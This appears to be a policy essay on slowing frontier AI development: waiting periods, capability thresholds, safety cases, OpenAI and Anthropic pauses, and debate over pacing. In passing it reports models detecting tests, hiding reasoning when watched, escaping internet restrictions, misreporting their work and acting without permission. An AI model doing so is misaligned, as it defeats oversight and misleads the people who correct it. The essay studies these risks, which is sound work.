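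These limits hold only if the gate covers every route to a stronger system. A rule about new training runs would still let a developer fine-tune an approved model or give it better tools. Staff could also use a model that is still awaiting approval to speed up research. The gate therefore has to apply to internal use as well as release, and the step limit has to count gains made after training.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

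Ord lists speed limits on monthly capability gains among the possible restrictions on AI that improves AI. Such a limit would directly target the steepness of the curve but would be very hard to enforce with current measurements. At the 89-day doubling rate, the time horizon grows by about 26% a month, while METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a twelvefold range. A regulator couldn't tell from such an estimate whether a company had kept to a 20% monthly limit or grown at twice that rate.

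On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible authority could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, starting when training ends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

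The table shows the most growth each wait would allow in a year if training took no time at all.

| Wait | Generations in a year | Growth if each generation is twice as capable | Growth if each is four times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold | 256-fold |

Training a frontier model takes far too long for anyone to produce 26 generations in a year, so the first row isn't a forecast, but it shows that a two-week wait would do little to limit growth if generations became very short. A 90-day wait with twofold steps would hold growth to about the rate at which the time horizon is growing now, but with fourfold steps it would allow much faster growth.

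Fourteen days is also about half the 20 working days, or four weeks, that the European code considers appropriate for most tests of serious risks. In the example where finding a fault, correcting it and checking the result takes 84 days, the work would just fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The authority's power to extend the wait is therefore important to the proposal, because it could turn a simple delay into a gate.

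Anthropic's wait exempts safety and security research, which makes sense because people need to study the new model. But according to Google DeepMind's plan, safety and capability researchers do many of the same tasks. A better way to train a model to be honest might also make the model better at research. Whoever enforces the rule would have to decide which experiments count as safety or security research.

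Other proposals would stop development at set levels of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that earlier company policies already set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

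OpenAI proposed its own version on the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether they could reliably monitor what a model was doing. This is a sensible place to start, because developers who can't monitor a model are unlikely to notice faults early enough to learn from them.

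OpenAI would set the levels using perplexity together with other tests. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models were behind much of the faster progress since 2024, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could have missed it. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

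The spacing of the thresholds matters as much as where they start. If each threshold is sixteen times as high as the last but the safeguards cover only a fourfold rise, a model could exceed what its safeguards cover before it reaches the next threshold. Developers would also need to test during a training run, or they might discover only at the end that the model had passed two thresholds.

### Safety cases for training runs

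With a safety case, no one has to decide in advance how many days are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI companies should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

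OpenAI's September proposal applies the idea to frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case for a run must cover a model that is still changing, so evidence from the first week may no longer apply in the fourth.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes how the process would work. The document must cover the training meant to make the model behave as intended, the barriers that contain it, and the monitoring. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The people running the training must respond to this report.

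Next, senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety, and a head or vice-president of research, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole.

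The automatic stop is particularly useful because it makes waiting the default. If an alert arrives at night and nobody responds, capability stops rising. The veto is weaker protection because everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI would give its internal oversight bodies access to the documents and give auditors enough access to check the claims, but neither group is described as having a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

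By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could go to outside customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these new requirements slow down releases. The first review matters more for automated research, because a model that employees can't use for practical work can do little to help build its successor.

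### What happened when companies stopped

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to expand monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

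Using smaller runs to check safeguards before a larger one is close to how a gate should work. But OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether the run restarted because the evidence was good enough or because the company was unwilling to wait longer.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. A rule requiring a clear result before release would have made OpenAI wait.

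Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. According to Help Net Security, the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computation for running the models. OpenAI had also not moved many of its paused experiments to more secure systems by 19 August.

OpenAI stopped for 11 days in September after a model got past its internet restrictions. It says that the stop had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access.

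OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.

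This is a good example of a company finding faults and acting on them before release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable model for safety, since Altman described the decision as a normal one about a product that users wouldn't have liked. Cancelling a release also doesn't necessarily slow research inside the company. If research continues after a version is skipped, the next model the public sees will be a larger step.

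In the summer, Anthropic halted its outside hacking tests and also paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The company then moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted this delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, and that it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work while continuing small-scale research. According to The Straits Times, the extra staff helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic has also held back full internal use of one frontier model. The delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

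All of these stops were short. At the 89-day doubling rate, the time horizon completes an eighth of a doubling in 11 days, about a sixth in two weeks, and almost half in six weeks. The stops gave engineers time to close known security holes, but none was long enough for a full three-month cycle with outside testers.

They were also voluntary, and Anthropic had already loosened its promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar exception. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without them.

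The companies paused more in 2026 while promising less. Those pauses are evidence that they will sometimes accept delays, but a safety plan that requires delays can't depend on each company deciding at the time whether it can accept them.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, and it released new models on 9 November. The essay accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could verify the dates if they could see records of what its chips are doing.

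### The argument over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan find three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that creating the option to slow down is a good response.

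They are uncertain how soon full automation will come, and they warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They therefore favour preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. This is a strong argument for starting now to develop ways to verify a slowdown, since governments couldn't build them in the few weeks that a fast takeoff might leave.

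Amodei went further in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto summarises its three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination that includes China. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

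Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delays by individual companies can work when a fault is obvious and rivals are far behind, but they are less likely to work when the evidence is ambiguous and a week's delay may lose the company customers.

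President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Opposition in both countries makes the third stage much harder, and each government can cite the other's reaction as a reason to refuse.

Some critics doubt the motives of companies that call for restraint. When Anthropic asked in June for the world to have the option of slowing down, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* observed that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but judged the company's leaders to be sincere. Their motives matter less if a rule slowing development applies equally to everyone and someone independent enforces it.

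Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, raises a different objection. It argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice, and that broad restrictions would ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. But it supports laws to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight.

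That distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how fast development should go. People could approve every major decision and still have too little time to understand the systems they approve. A gate with a step limit would address part of the objection, because companies could use AI in research as much as they liked between gates. Davidson, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is when it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously".

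Amodei rejects a full pause. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no reason to expect the company would notice in time. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that every relevant country and company joined, since the worry about rivals wouldn't apply.

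Mowshowitz also worries about enforcement. He thinks companies could write risk reports that satisfied the law without revealing much, and that tests and audits achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. He reports that evaluators were promised "employee-like" access but have not received all that this implied, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's legislative proposal would let authorities block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which is the power a gate needs. It would still need officials able to judge the evidence and willing to use that power.

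### Rivals and stockpiles

If the most careful company slows down, a less careful one may take the lead. According to Amodei, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead could wait for one full oversight cycle before a rival caught up. After that, its caution would no longer slow the frontier, because the rival would be setting the pace.

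If all the US companies waited together, a lead of six to twelve months would give them time for two to four such cycles. This is the best argument for common rules. But even a national slowdown would have a limit unless other countries joined or the US kept its lead in some other way. Mowshowitz thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and both believe the US has time for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, where each could at least learn what the others are doing.

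A long pause could also make the next step larger. Companies would keep buying chips and developing better methods, then use all of it in the first training run after the pause. Altman had this danger in mind in 2023 when he argued that less spare hardware would make a slow takeoff more likely.

Davidson's growth rates indicate the size of the problem. If effective compute would normally grow fivefold a year, six months of accumulation would make the next run about 2.2 times as large; at a hundredfold a year, it would be ten times as large. Progress that would have been gradual would then arrive in one jump, and safeguards might have improved much less over the same six months.

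Stopping all research would prevent ideas from piling up, but it would also stop experiments that help people find and fix faults. Anthropic's decision to continue small-scale research during its delay allows such experiments but also lets ideas pile up. If AI systems were doing that research, ideas could accumulate far faster than they have in the past.

A limit on step size deals with most of this. If the safeguards covered a fourfold increase in effective compute, a company with a tenfold stockpile would have to use it in at least two steps, with a full oversight cycle after the first. The larger the stockpile, the more tempted the company would be to skip that cycle, which is a reason to prefer frequent gates to one long pause. At fivefold growth a year, a company would build up about a 1.5-fold increase during a three-month pause, compared with fivefold during a year-long one.
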